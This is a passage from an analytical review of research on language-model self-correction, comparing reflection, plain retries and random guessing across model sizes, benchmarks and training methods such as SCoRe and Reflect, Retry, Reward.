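They then replaced the model's revisions with random guesses. CommonSenseQA has five options, and each failure rules one out. After k wrong answers, 5 − k options remain, so a guess is right with probability 1/(5 − k). The first guess fixes a quarter of the failures and the second fixes a third of the rest, so two guesses fix half of the failures.

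| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Up to two rounds of revision with labels | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Up to two random guesses with labels | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Up to four random guesses with labels | 100% | 100% |

Guessing nearly matched GPT-3.5 and clearly beat GPT-4. GPT-4 probably kept or repeated some wrong answers, which the guessing procedure never does. The printed prompt for the maths questions instructs the model to find problems with its answer but doesn't state that the answer is wrong, so a model that is confident in its first answer may keep it.

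Random guessing fixes the same share of any model's failures, so a weaker model, which fails more often, gains more points from it. Extra attempts can therefore favour weak models on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended tasks have no short list of options to eliminate, so guessing does not help.

### Nine models told to try again

Renze and Guven tested retrying separately from reflecting. After a wrong answer, they told the model only that it was wrong and had it answer again. The table lists the nine models by first-attempt accuracy. The last column gives the repair rate when the model also had its own explanation of the error, which it wrote while it could see the correct answer.

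| Model | First attempt | Points gained by retrying | Repair rate, retry only | Repair rate, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% | 7.5 | 11% | 23% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6% | 10.5 | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.6% | 9.0 | 22% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 61.7% | 10.7 | 28% | 34% |
| Command R+ | 64.1% | 10.4 | 29% | 36% |
| Mistral Large | 72.3% | 4.6 | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1% | 6.2 | 25% | 24% |
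| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 4.1 | 19% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2% | 5.7 | 27% | 56% |

All nine models improved without reflecting. Their gains in points roughly follow the curve predicted by resampling arithmetic, with the largest gains for models of middling accuracy and smaller ones for the weakest and strongest. The weakest model had the lowest repair rate, but above about 60% accuracy, the repair rate has no clear relationship with model strength.

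The attempts were not independent, though, because Renze and Guven set the temperature to zero, so the answers changed only because the prompt had changed. They suggest that a model told of its mistake either answers more carefully or picks its second choice. Random guessing could explain the results about as well. The questions have four or five options, so guessing among the untried ones would correct 25% to 33% of failures, and no model exceeded that range.

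Retrying without an explanation gave every model at least 38% of the gain it got from retrying with one. GPT-4 gained 4.1 points from retrying alone and 9.0 with an explanation, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing extra from the explanation. Beyond the gain from retrying, the explanation raised the repair rate by 28 percentage points for Llama 2 70B and 12 for Llama 2 7B, which supports the claim that larger models benefit more, at least within that family. But it raised the rate by 29 points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4, so the trend does not continue among stronger models. The writers of these explanations also knew the correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about reflection on pass or fail feedback alone.

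### A baseline that never improved

One reply is that when Shinn and colleagues had agents retry their failed HotPotQA questions without reflection, as a baseline, the agents solved none of them, even at a temperature of 0.7.

The rerun by Bai and colleagues weakens this reply. Their agent without memory went from 36 to 50 correct answers, repairing 14 of its 64 failures. The agent with every reflection in its prompt was one or two questions ahead after the second, third and fourth attempts, but finished at 49. The 95% interval for the final difference runs from 5 points worse to 3 points better, so reflection may have helped slightly or not at all, but it cannot have helped by close to the 12 to 25 points in Reflexion's own table.

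The two experiments used different models, which might explain why one baseline improved and the other did not. Still, zero improvement is unlikely to occur by chance. In the rerun, the agent without memory fixed an average of about 6% of its remaining failures on each retry. At that rate, an agent with 61 failures, the number GPT-4 had with ReAct, would have about a 2% chance of fixing none of them in one round.

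A lack of variety between attempts is one possible cause. *ContraPrompt* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts by comparing failed and successful attempts, sets the temperature to 1.0 because retries at lower temperatures tend to repeat the same failed reasoning with small changes in wording. It gives no measurements of this, and a temperature of 0.7 is not especially low.

Bai and colleagues measured repetition. In some runs, a program hid the stored reflections on a random share of attempts. On HotPotQA, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 20.0% of attempts without reflections and 4.9% with them. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the figures were 37.6% and 10.9%. Across all the runs, no exact repeat succeeded, whereas new sequences succeeded 6% of the time on HotPotQA and 19% on ALFWorld. The lower repetition rate with reflections fits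 the drop in copying that Kwon and colleagues found when they added a reflection to the prompt. A higher temperature might achieve some of the same effect with less compute.

Reflections also helped much less in the ALFWorld rerun than in the original. Within six attempts, the agent completed 76.1% of the 134 tasks with reflections and 74.6% without, a difference of two tasks. Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-point lead, though over 12 attempts and with an older model. With reflections, the new agent reached 76.1% by its third attempt and then stopped improving, which is inconsistent with a constant CS.

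The two agents had nearly equal totals but completed different tasks. The agent with reflections completed 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other completed. The agent did best, at 81.3%, when the program showed it the reflections on about three quarters of attempts, although its lead over the other two conditions on the final attempt could be due to chance. Reflections probably help when they are right but keep the agent stuck when they are wrong, which would make an occasional attempt without them useful.

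### Bare prompts to try again

In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis (2025) lets a model retry a problem whenever its answer is wrong, with no written diagnosis of the error. The paper reports that this often beats more elaborate reasoning methods that use written feedback.

A bare prompt to try again works less well when the model can see its earlier attempts and keeps repeating them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on maths problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer. They then told it to try again after each wrong answer, for up to five answers. When all five were wrong, the model had given the same answer every time in about 70% of cases.

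Ordinary reinforcement learning makes repetition more likely because it concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent samples match with probability Σ q(y)². A model that gives one wrong answer 80% of the time will therefore give it on both attempts 64% of the time, even if the first attempt has no influence on the second.

Liu and colleagues also counted the share of distinct answers that existing models gave over several turns, before and after reinforcement learning.

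| Model size | Training method | Distinct answers before training | Distinct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |

Training reduced the variety of answers in all four. The larger models varied their answers more before and after training, so they could do better on retries without understanding their mistakes any better. But each row involves a different training method, so the table is only weak evidence of an effect of size.

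Models can learn to make better use of a simple request to try again. Liu and colleagues trained five small models on conversations in which every wrong answer received only that request. They then compared five successive answers from these models with five independent attempts from conventionally trained ones. On maths problems similar to those used in training, the new training raised success from 74.8% to 83.6% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 79.7% to 88.5% for the 3B model and from 85.1% to 93.0% for the 7B model. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, but the share of failures removed rises with model size, from 35% to 43% to 53%.

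That looks like an advantage for larger models, and it appears with only pass or fail feedback. However, the new training also improved first answers, so not all of the gain comes from using earlier failures. In principle, a model that can see its past attempts should never do worse than one that can't, because it could ignore them. The 70% figure shows that models don't reliably ignore them.

### Reflection at equal cost

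Writing a reflection takes computation that could go toward another attempt, so a fair comparison gives methods with and without reflection the same amount of computation and the same stopping rule.

Olausson and colleagues tested repair on programming tasks, using real unit tests and error messages. They counted every program a model wrote, whether a first attempt or a repair, and compared the result with the same number of fresh programs. On APPS, GPT-4 with ten first attempts and one repair of each solved 1.05 times as many tasks as it did with 20 fresh attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh attempts. Repair did better with more first attempts, probably because one of them was then more likely to be nearly right.

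On these tasks, repair beat fresh attempts by up to 8% with the stronger model, GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 it did only slightly better than fresh attempts, and only with the largest numbers of first attempts. This is some of the best evidence that stronger models gain more, because extra attempts can't explain the difference, although the feedback was much richer than pass or fail. On HumanEval, the weaker model gained more. Repair beat fresh attempts by up to 10% with Code Llama but by at most 3% with GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly everything. Olausson and colleagues also found that the success rates of repair and resampling rise together as tasks get easier, which makes it hard to predict which will do better.

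With no outside signal, reflection does worse. Mirzaei compared three forced rounds of reflection with a majority vote over independent answers, allowing both the same number of generated tokens. He also had each model pick the best of eight answers it had generated, and compared that choice with the most common of the eight. The table shows the difference from voting in percentage points.

| Qwen2.5 model | Reflection, grade-school maths | Reflection, competition maths | Picking the best, grade-school maths | Picking the best, competition maths |
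|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −5.0 | −9.0 | −8.0 | −11.3 |
| 3B | −5.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −17.3 |
| 7B | −5.5 | −10.1 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

Larger models were better at judging their own answers, and by 7 billion parameters choosing among them worked about as well as voting, but reflection still did worse. On competition maths, the 7B model's three rounds of reflection used about 3,200 tokens, enough for six independent answers. A pass signal would protect right answers from revision, but it would also let resampling succeed with a single correct answer instead of a majority.

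The most recent comparison uses real outcomes and current models. Bai and colleagues gave three inexpensive models up to six attempts at each task, with the same first attempt in every condition. The benchmarks included MiniWoB, a set of small tasks on web pages, and WebShop, the simulated shop on which Reflexion originally failed to help.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
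|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Most of the final success came without reflection. On MiniWoB, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 first attempts and repaired 76 of them by retrying, compared with 86 with Reflexion. Reflection had its clearest benefit on WebShop, where GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points (95% interval 8 to 25). With retries alone, GPT-5.4 nano was the weakest of the three models on that benchmark and GLM-4.7-FlashX was the strongest, but GLM-4.7-FlashX did worse with reflection. Three models from three developers can't establish a trend in either direction, but the benefit beyond retrying did not grow with strength here. The comparison also favored Reflexion, because it matched the number of attempts but not the tokens used to write and read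 the reflections.

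## Which errors stronger models have left

Models' retries are not directly comparable, even when every model gets the same number of attempts, because each model retries only the tasks it failed. A stronger model has already solved the easier tasks, so its repair rate is measured on harder ones than a weaker model's. Reflection may therefore look less useful in a stronger model even when that model is better at reflecting.

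### Equal skill, different repair rates

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Each can fix 60% of its slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, and 10% of its misunderstandings of a problem.

| Model | Slips | Misunderstandings | Expected repairs | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30 | 10 | 18 + 1 = 19 | 48% |
| Stronger | 2 | 8 | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 | 20% |

The two models are equally good at repairing each kind of error, but the weaker one repairs more than twice as large a share of its errors overall. Even if the stronger model could repair 75% of its slips and 15% of its misunderstandings, its overall rate would be only 27%, still below the weaker model's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

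The bias can also go in the opposite direction if the stronger model has the knowledge it needs and most of its failures are slips. If eight of its ten failures were slips, it would fix 50% of them. Only data can show which effect is larger.

Stronger models' errors may be harder to find. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to criticise, even among summaries in which people had found a flaw.

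### The error depth hypothesis

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three models on 500 of the more complex problems in a grade-school maths benchmark. Li used the answer key to select the problems each model got wrong, then asked the model to check its solution and correct any errors. In separate tests, the model judged whether its solution was right, tried again using its own guess at where the error was, or went through up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

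| Model | First accuracy | Failures | Judged wrong | Corrected in one round | Corrected with guessed location | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

In one round, DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 failures, GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148. Li proposes the error depth hypothesis to explain why DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share. The hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A deep error is flawed logic or a misreading of the problem, and a shallow error is a calculation mistake. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 22% of DeepSeek's.

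The one-round results support this only weakly. DeepSeek's 95% interval runs from 6% to 35%, which contains all of GPT-3.5's interval of 20% to 34%. Three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. The models also come from three companies, so they differ in much more than strength.

The error types are uncertain too, because each model labelled its own errors, and a model that misunderstands a problem may well mislabel the misunderstanding. DeepSeek's percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) can't cover all 30 of its errors, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44% or 22%. They would fit 9, 18 or 27 errors.

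Even if the labels are accurate, they don't predict the correction rates. Claude 3 Haiku's share of calculation mistakes lies between those of DeepSeek and GPT-3.5. If all three models were equally good at repairing each type of mistake, its correction rate would also lie between theirs, at about 20%. Its actual rate was the highest of the three.

The three-round results show a much larger gap, but solving the problem again could explain most of the weaker models' success. If a model had the same chance of a correction in each round as in the one-round test, and kept each success, GPT-3.5 would correct 61% of its failures within three rounds and Claude 3 Haiku 64%, close to the actual 68% and 61%. Claude 3 Haiku also judged only a tenth of its failed answers to be wrong, and Li suggests that it may have corrected some errors by accident while solving the problem again.

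The same calculation gives 42% for DeepSeek, which reached only 20%. Its remaining failures do seem unusually stubborn.

None of this tests pass or fail feedback, because Li never told the models that their solutions were wrong. Telling them would help most with failures they don't notice, so it could change the ranking. Li also concludes that location hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected eight failures with the hints and five without. The difference is too small to mean much, though it is the opposite of what one would expect if only the weaker models could benefit from looking for their errors.

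### Failures caused by bad questions

Some persistent failures come from errors in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 300 questions from the benchmark that Li used. They removed 26 bad questions and corrected one wrong answer in the key. One of the bad questions begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls".

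Faulty questions caused 48% of the models' errors on the original set, or about five per model. DeepSeek-V3 made only three errors on the 274 questions that remained after the faulty ones were removed.

Faulty questions distort a strong model's repair rate more because they make up a larger share of its failures. At the same average rate, they would account for about eight of each model's failures in Li's experiment. If no model corrected any of these, excluding them would raise DeepSeek's one-round rate from 17% to 23% and GPT-3.5's only from 27% to 28%. If there were thirteen, excluding them would close the gap. Li selected complex problems, so the true number could be higher or lower.

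The same problem affects HotPotQA, the source of Reflexion's main results with pass or fail feedback. Vendrow and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each of three reading benchmarks, including HotPotQA, and removed between 41 and 86 from each. Many of the removed questions were so open-ended that the answer key could not list every acceptable answer. A model that fails such a question has to guess the expected wording, as in the earlier example where "novelist" passed and "novelist and screenwriter" did not.

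### The task can matter more than the model

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compares five models on several tasks without outside feedback. One is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which means setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. The others are BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows repair rates calculated from the paper's counts of wrong answers that became right or stayed wrong.

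| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 9% | 25% | 16% |

Gemini Pro (version 3 on the first three tasks, 2.5 on the last) had the highest first-attempt accuracy on all four. It failed only seven SAT puzzles and repaired all of them, so the few errors a strong model still makes are not necessarily hard to fix. On the open-ended BBEH questions, it repaired a much smaller share of its errors than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the error depth hypothesis predicts. But the two models repaired nearly equal shares on the multiple-choice BBEH questions, where guessing may have helped.

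Every model repaired about half or more of its SAT failures, but no more than 27% of its failures on any other task. Differences in how easily answers can be checked probably explain much of this gap.

The researchers also had two language models rate 23 BBEH tasks for how easy their answers are to check. The average gain from self-correction rose with this rating (a correlation of 0.65) but was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the models' first answers (0.05). Logic puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. These figures also count right answers that the models changed to wrong ones, so they don't measure only how well the models fix errors.

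*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of college-level questions about materials, shows how misleading those gains can be. Five models answered the questions, looked for problems in their answers and revised them. The revisions improved 233 answers and worsened 342. About two thirds of the first answers were right, so the models fixed roughly one in seven wrong answers and spoiled one in ten right ones.

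The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The loss can shrink on harder questions even if models are no better at repairing their failures there, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, harder questions leave fewer right answers to spoil. For example, a model that fixes 14% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones at every level loses 4 points where its initial accuracy is 75% and gains 2 where it is 50%. Their difficulty levels are also based on the length of models' responses, so a hard question may only be one that draws long responses.

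Models can evidently repair some deep errors without help, since wrong formulas and conceptual errors together accounted for 52.8% of the successful corrections. Calculation errors accounted for 25.1%. These are shares of the successes, so they don't show how often models repair each type of error.

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each model reviewed its answer up to ten times, stopping when it found no errors.

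| Questions | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o mini, before | GPT-4o mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exams | 87.8% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| Spanish specialist exams | 91.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Research abstracts | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

With reflection, GPT-4o answered about 13 more of the 1,273 US exam questions correctly, and GPT-4o mini about 15 more. GPT-4o had only half as many failures as GPT-4o mini, so it fixed a larger share of them. On the Spanish exams, GPT-4o answered just two fewer questions correctly. Neither model gained a clear advantage from reflection, and whether scores rose or fell depended mostly on the question set.

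### Giving every model the same mistakes

The most direct way to remove the selection problem is to have every model correct the same answers. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) did this with eight models' answers to questions from 15 datasets. One condition used the answer key to limit corrections to the wrong answers.

About 48.4% of the collected answers were right. GPT-4's corrections raised this to 74.8%, so it repaired 51% of the wrong answers ((74.8 − 48.4) / 51.6).

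GPT-4 also answered 74.3% of the questions correctly from scratch. Even if these included all of the 48.4% that had a right answer in the collection, GPT-4 must have solved about (74.3 − 48.4) / 51.6, or 50%, of the others. The last column gives this minimum where it is informative. The minimums are approximate because the scores are averages over datasets.

| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Minimum solved from scratch |
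|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | |
| Llama 2 13B | 5% | |
| Llama 2 70B | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 50% |

When given the same mistakes to correct, the stronger models clearly repaired more of them, contrary to the pattern in Li's results. But they did little or no better when they saw the wrong answer than when they started afresh. Their higher repair rates may therefore come entirely from being better at solving the questions rather than from diagnosing the mistakes.

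Solving problems and correcting solutions are somewhat different skills, though. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same set of solutions, half of them wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Math had the highest score when answering from scratch, 67.6%, but scored only 58.7% when correcting the solutions. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 59.3% from scratch and 65.6% when correcting.

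Part of o1-mini's lead may come from an unusually low starting score. On college maths it first scored 20.1%, about half what the other models scored, and rose to 44.1% after reviewing its own answers. Many of its first failures were probably errors in the form of the answer, which take little diagnosis to fix.

A model may also be unable to recognise an error because it still holds the false belief that caused it. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) describes tests in which PaLM 2 models of several sizes judged their own and each other's answers. Larger models judged their own maths answers better than smaller ones did. On questions that invite common misconceptions, models of every size did about as well as random guessing. This is a more convincing example of a deep error than a model's own label for its mistake.

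Other errors only look deep. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to flawed solutions of maths problems. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Self-Correction Bench measures how much less often models correct an error in their own output than the same error in a user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, this shortfall averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the shortfall by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct errors they had left alone.

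Planted errors may be easier for models to catch than natural ones. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors as though a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors.

Critiques from a weaker model can also show whether a stronger model is able to fix its remaining errors. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved about 72% of competition maths problems on its first attempt improved with critiques from one that solved 40%. The critiques still helped more than giving the stronger model extra attempts without them. The stronger model could therefore solve some of the problems it had failed, although low-quality critiques could remove the benefit.

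A better test of reflection would combine these designs. Researchers would collect failed attempts from several models, remove faulty questions, and give every attempt to every model with only the verdict that it failed. Each model would reflect and try again, and would separately attempt the same task without seeing the failure. For model m and failed attempt j, the benefit of reflection is

B(m, j) = P(m passes after reflecting on j) − P(m passes from scratch)

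Averaging B over the same attempts for every model would remove the difference in what the models have left to fix. Dai and colleagues' test with 572 faulty functions came close, but it did not include attempts from scratch, and it used mistakes that the tested models had not made themselves. A new set of attempts should include each model's own mistakes, in case models read those differently. The tasks would have to be hard enough that even the strongest model often fails them from scratch, or reflection could do little to help it.

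## Training smaller models to reflect

If the ability to learn from a failure depends on size itself, training should not give it to a small model. Several groups have trained small models to reflect, and the models' scores usually rise, sometimes by a lot. But a model's second attempt can improve simply because training made it better at the task, and it has learned to reflect only if it has become better at diagnosing its failures.

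### Two ways to earn the same reward

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) studied intrinsic self-correction in Google's Gemini models, where nothing tells the model at test time whether its first answer was right. Using ordinary reinforcement learning to reward correct second answers improved both answers, but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by learning to fix its first answer or by learning to answer well at once and then change nothing, and the model mostly learned to change nothing.

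Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answer close to what it would have written before training. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus of

α × (r_2 − r_1)

where r_1 and r_2 are the rewards for the two answers (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and α is 10. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns a large bonus, and spoiling a right one costs just as much.

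| Task and model | Version | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Maths, Gemini 1.5 Flash | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 14.5% |
| HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro | Before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 17.1% |
| HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 31.9% |

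In maths, training turned an 11.2-point drop in accuracy between the first and second answers into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. A pass signal would have protected the right answers without any training.

The programming result is better evidence that training can teach correction. Training raised the number of programs the model fixed from 13 to about 25, out of 164, without improving its first answers.

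Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, to make three attempts at each maths problem. Partway through training, which had so far held its earlier answers fixed, it scored 16.6% on the first attempt and 23.2% on the third. After the last stage, which let the first answer improve as well, it scored 23.0% and 24.0%. Most of the earlier gain between attempts probably came from a better ability to solve the problems rather than to correct answers, and that ability showed in the first answer once training allowed it.

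### Rewarding only the reflection

Training a separate model to write the reflections is one way to keep a model from simply learning the task. In *Retroformer* (2023), a small model such as Llama 7B reads the failed attempt and writes a reflection for a larger model, the actor, which tries again. The actor's parameters stay fixed, while the small model learns through reinforcement learning based on ratings of its reflections.

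Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, instead had one model do everything but rewarded only part of what it wrote. Their method works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether it passed.
2. If it failed, the model gets a prompt that tells it so and asks for a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. The model tries again with its explanation in the conversation.
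4. If the second attempt passes, training makes the words of the explanation more likely. It uses GRPO, but sets the advantage of every token outside the explanation to zero.

The model therefore never gets a direct reward for a correct answer. To save time, Bensal and colleagues first collected tasks that each model had failed at least once in up to 64 tries, and trained only on those failures. Llama 3.1 8B needed fewer than 2,000 different requests to learn one of the two tasks.

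That task was function calling, in which the model reads a user's request and a list of software tools, then has to choose the right tool and fill in its settings exactly as in the reference answer. In the other task, Countdown, the model has to combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23. The feedback in both tasks was only pass or fail. The repair rates in the next two tables are calculated from the accuracies.

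Function calling, 12,000 test requests:

| Model | First try, before | Second try, before | Repair rate, before | First try, after | Second try, after | Repair rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 3% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 8% |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 47.5% | 50.2% | 5% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 9% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 17% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 20% |
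| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8% | 76.9% | 30% | | | |
| Qwen2 72B | 73.7% | 76.6% | 11% | | | |
| Palmyra X4 (73B) | 79.9% | 83.5% | 18% | | | |

Countdown, 15,000 test problems:

| Model | First try, before | Second try, before | Repair rate, before | First try, after | Second try, after | Repair rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 4% | 34.9% | 45.0% | 16% |
| Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8% | 31.8% | 7% | 33.3% | 38.6% | 8% |
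| Qwen2.5 3B | 18.8% | 29.0% | 13% | 33.9% | 47.3% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 8.8% | 13.8% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 9% | 41.6% | 50.3% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2% | 8.8% | 17.8% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.6% | 45.1% | 11% | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 25.5% | 10% | | | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.2% | 49.9% | 9% | | | |
| Palmyra X4 (73B) | 46.8% | 51.6% | 9% | | | |

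The untrained models are also a useful test of the size claim, because they come from a few families and get only pass or fail feedback. In function calling, larger models repaired a larger share of their failures in both the Qwen and Llama families. In Countdown, Qwen2.5's repair rate rose between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and then stayed at 9% to 11% up to 72 billion. These results were not compared with plain retries, so the increases may not come from better reflection.

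Bensal and colleagues report headline gains of 34.7 points in Countdown and 18.1 points in function calling. Both gains are for 1.5B models and compare second tries before and after training.

Their claim that trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters beat untrained ones ten times larger also depends on second tries. The trained 7B models beat the untrained 72B ones by 0.7 points in function calling and 0.4 in Countdown, but were still behind on first tries. Those leads are small enough to be due to chance. The trained 3B model's lead over the untrained 32B model in Countdown is clearer, at 2.2 points. The trained 1.5B model almost tied with the 32B model in Countdown, but in function calling it was far behind even the untrained 7B model.

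Training also narrowed the gap between the small models. On second tries at Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B led the 1.5B model by 28 points before training and by 5 points afterwards, so most of that gap was not fixed by model size. Bensal and colleagues did not train the 32B and 72B models, which might have pulled ahead again with training.

### Better reflection or better answers

Most of the improvement appeared on the first try, when the model had no failure to reflect on. Averaged over the trained models, first-try gains accounted for 87% of the second-try gain in function calling and 77% in Countdown. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improved the models' reasoning in general, but it seems more likely that the models learned the two tasks. Scores on four other benchmarks hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2 points lower on two sets of maths problems after learning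 Countdown.

Models could learn to solve the problems even though only the explanation earned a reward. A model can work out the right equation in its explanation, and rewarding that text trains it to solve the problem. Bensal and colleagues also observe that the explanations became shorter and more general with training. A model can learn from a note that would help with any Countdown problem without diagnosing a particular failure.

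Retries also seem to have improved. Because repair rates tend to rise with first-try accuracy, it is fairer to compare models with similar first-try scores. After training, Qwen2 7B passed 72.2% of first tries and repaired 18% of its failures, while the untrained 72B model passed 73.7% and repaired 11%. In Countdown, the trained 1.5B model repaired 16% of its failures, while the untrained 7B and 32B models, which had similar first-try scores, repaired 9% and 11%.

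This comparison can't show whether the explanations became more accurate or the models just varied their answers more. Bensal and colleagues don't report results for retrying without an explanation or for ordinary GRPO on first answers. Both would be needed to separate the effect of reflecting from the effects of extra attempts and practice.

### A comparison with plain retries

Li, Dong and colleagues did include plain retries in *ReflectEvo* (2025). They had small models write many reflections on their failed answers, told only whether each answer was correct, and trained the models on these reflections in several ways. An untrained copy of the model always wrote the first answer, so training could change only the reflection and the second answer. One training method paired reflections on the same failure and taught the model to prefer the one followed by a right answer over the one followed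 by a wrong answer.

| Model | Task | First answer | Plain retry | Retry with reflection | Retry after training on reflection pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | LogiQA (logic) | 30.2% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Maths | 14.4% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Programming | 28.4% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | BIG-bench | 38.2% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | LogiQA (logic) | 42.4% | 64.4% | 56.8% | |
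| Llama 3 70B | Maths | 40.8% | 49.6% | 48.6% | |
| Llama 3 70B | Programming | 66.2% | 71.0% | 73.0% | |
| Llama 3 70B | BIG-bench | 48.0% | 67.0% | 64.4% | |

Without training, the 70B model did worse with reflection than with a plain retry on three of the four tasks, and its losses there were larger than the 8B model's. A 22-billion-parameter Mistral model also gained no more from reflection than a 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models improved a lot on their second attempts, but not because of the written reflection.

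Training on pairs of reflections raised the 8B model's score above both kinds of untrained retry on every task except maths. This is fairly good evidence that a small model can learn to write more useful reflections.

Li and colleagues got their best results by also training on the corrected answers, which teaches the task more directly. The 8B model then reached 71.2% on BIG-bench, ahead of the untrained 70B model, and 49.4% on LogiQA. But after ordinary training on questions and answers, with no reflection, its first answers already scored 61.6% and 46.6%. LogiQA questions have four options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would reach about 53%.

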